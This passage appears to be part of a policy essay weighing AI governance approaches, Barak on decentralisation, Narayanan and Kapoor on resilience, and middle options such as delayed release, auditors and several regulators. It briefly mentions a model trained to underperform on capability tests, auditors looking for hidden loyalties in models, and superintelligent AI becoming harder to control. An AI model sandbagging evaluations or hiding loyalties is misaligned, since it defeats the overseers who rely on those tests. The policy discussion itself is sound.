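In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a careful laboratory or a well-behaved AI. Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real. But governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy period, and the NSA was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. Barak thinks neither threat justified the loss of liberty.

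Barak recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers to replace the mainframes that large organisations owned. This happened, but Barak does not expect AI to become decentralised by itself, because better models have needed ever larger data centres. People would have to choose to spread control over AI. Barak also doubts that a centralised system would ever lead to a decentralised future.

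Barak's examples are persuasive about surveillance, which a country can regret and reform, but changing policy after an engineered pandemic would not undo the harm. The principle also leaves a lot undecided. Five competing companies with gated models would not be a monopoly, but Howard would still object because all five might refuse the same people.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They reject the assumption that safety depends on keeping AI from the wrong people, an approach they call nonproliferation.

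Their first objection is that many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the price of training one is small for a government. As costs fall, enforcement would have to become harsher to have the same effect. Their second is that a society which relies on keeping models secret has little else to protect it if the weights leak. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

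Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no similar past events from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This criticism applies equally to Davidson's 10% and to any estimate of a catastrophe from open weights, so it favours neither side. Also, if governments waited for good statistics, they would never act against a disaster that happens only once.

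Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government, and encouraging software developers to use AI for defence. Other measures, such as promoting open models and having several regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, and they recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

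Both sides worry about too many people relying on the same system. Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction would cause this, because a few approved models would run everywhere and one flaw would affect them all. Bostrom thinks openness might cause it, because developers who can copy one another's code will build similar systems. Researchers could test this by checking how often the same attack works on models from different companies, and whether it works more often on models built from shared weights.

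Resilience and delay also depend on each other, because a head start helps only those who use it to repair their software. But the two compete for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep models from bad actors may divert resources from patching and better infrastructure. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI.

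The three arguments lead to similar proposals even in biology, the hardest case for resilience. Bostrom wants a few monitored companies to make DNA, Howard suggests securing the machines that print it, and Narayanan and Kapoor support limits on dangerous materials and equipment. A government could do all of this without deciding who may download a model. These measures would not stop every attack, but they would also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

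### Middle options

Between publishing every model and locking the best ones away, there are several measures that earlier rulers tried in some form.

#### Delayed release

A developer can hold back a model while defenders prepare. The encryption rules are the best precedent, because they probably gave intelligence agencies time without stopping anyone determined. Z.ai's two-week delay is a cautionary example, because the safeguards on GLM-5.3 failed anyway. Factories install software fixes much more slowly than browsers do, so no fixed delay will suit both.

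A delay should also have an end date. The opponents of English licensing only had to block the renewal of an Act, but if the Act had been permanent, they would have needed both Houses to agree to repeal it.

#### Wider access for defenders

The Church's reading licences for Italian physicians kept useful knowledge in circulation but favoured people with connections. An AI developer that chooses its partners by invitation is likely to favour them too. It could instead give access to anyone who does a certain job, such as maintaining widely used software or protecting a hospital's network, and check only that they do that job.

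Giving more people privileged access does not necessarily make a system fairer. Companies that get early access to the best models may lose interest in opening them to others, much as John Wolfe stopped attacking the stationers' privileges once he had a share in them.

#### Published criteria

In June 2026 Anthropic had to guess what the authorities objected to, as Catholic printers did before the first Roman Index. Published criteria would let a developer know in advance what it had to fix, and would make it easier to see whether officials were treating one company differently.

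The drawback of published rules is that people design around them, as English newspaper publishers did to avoid the stamp duty. An AI developer could similarly keep a model just below a computing threshold. Criteria based on how a model performs in tests are harder to avoid, but a developer might still train the model to do badly on those tests.

#### A right of appeal

A right of appeal would have helped companies under the old encryption rules, which gave them no way to challenge a refused licence in court. It is much less useful in an emergency. Shutdowns continued in India despite the Supreme Court's ruling, and the June order ended sooner than most lawsuits would have. It would be better for sudden orders to lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms them, so that the government has to go to court instead of the customers.

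#### Outside auditors

Auditors could look for dangerous abilities, weak security and the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear, without the developer having to publish its weights. Bostrom's case for partial openness supports this, because outsiders have less reason to believe a system is safe. Unlike the stationers, who searched their competitors' premises, an AI auditor should have no stake in the companies it inspects or in their rivals.

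Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one. German radio is evidence for their view, since a single takeover in 1932 put the whole system in the government's hands. The Edict of Worms is evidence against it, because one sympathetic prince could shelter Luther and let his printers carry on. Several regulators would make abuse harder if a developer had to satisfy all of them, but they would make evasion easier if the developer could choose the most lenient one.
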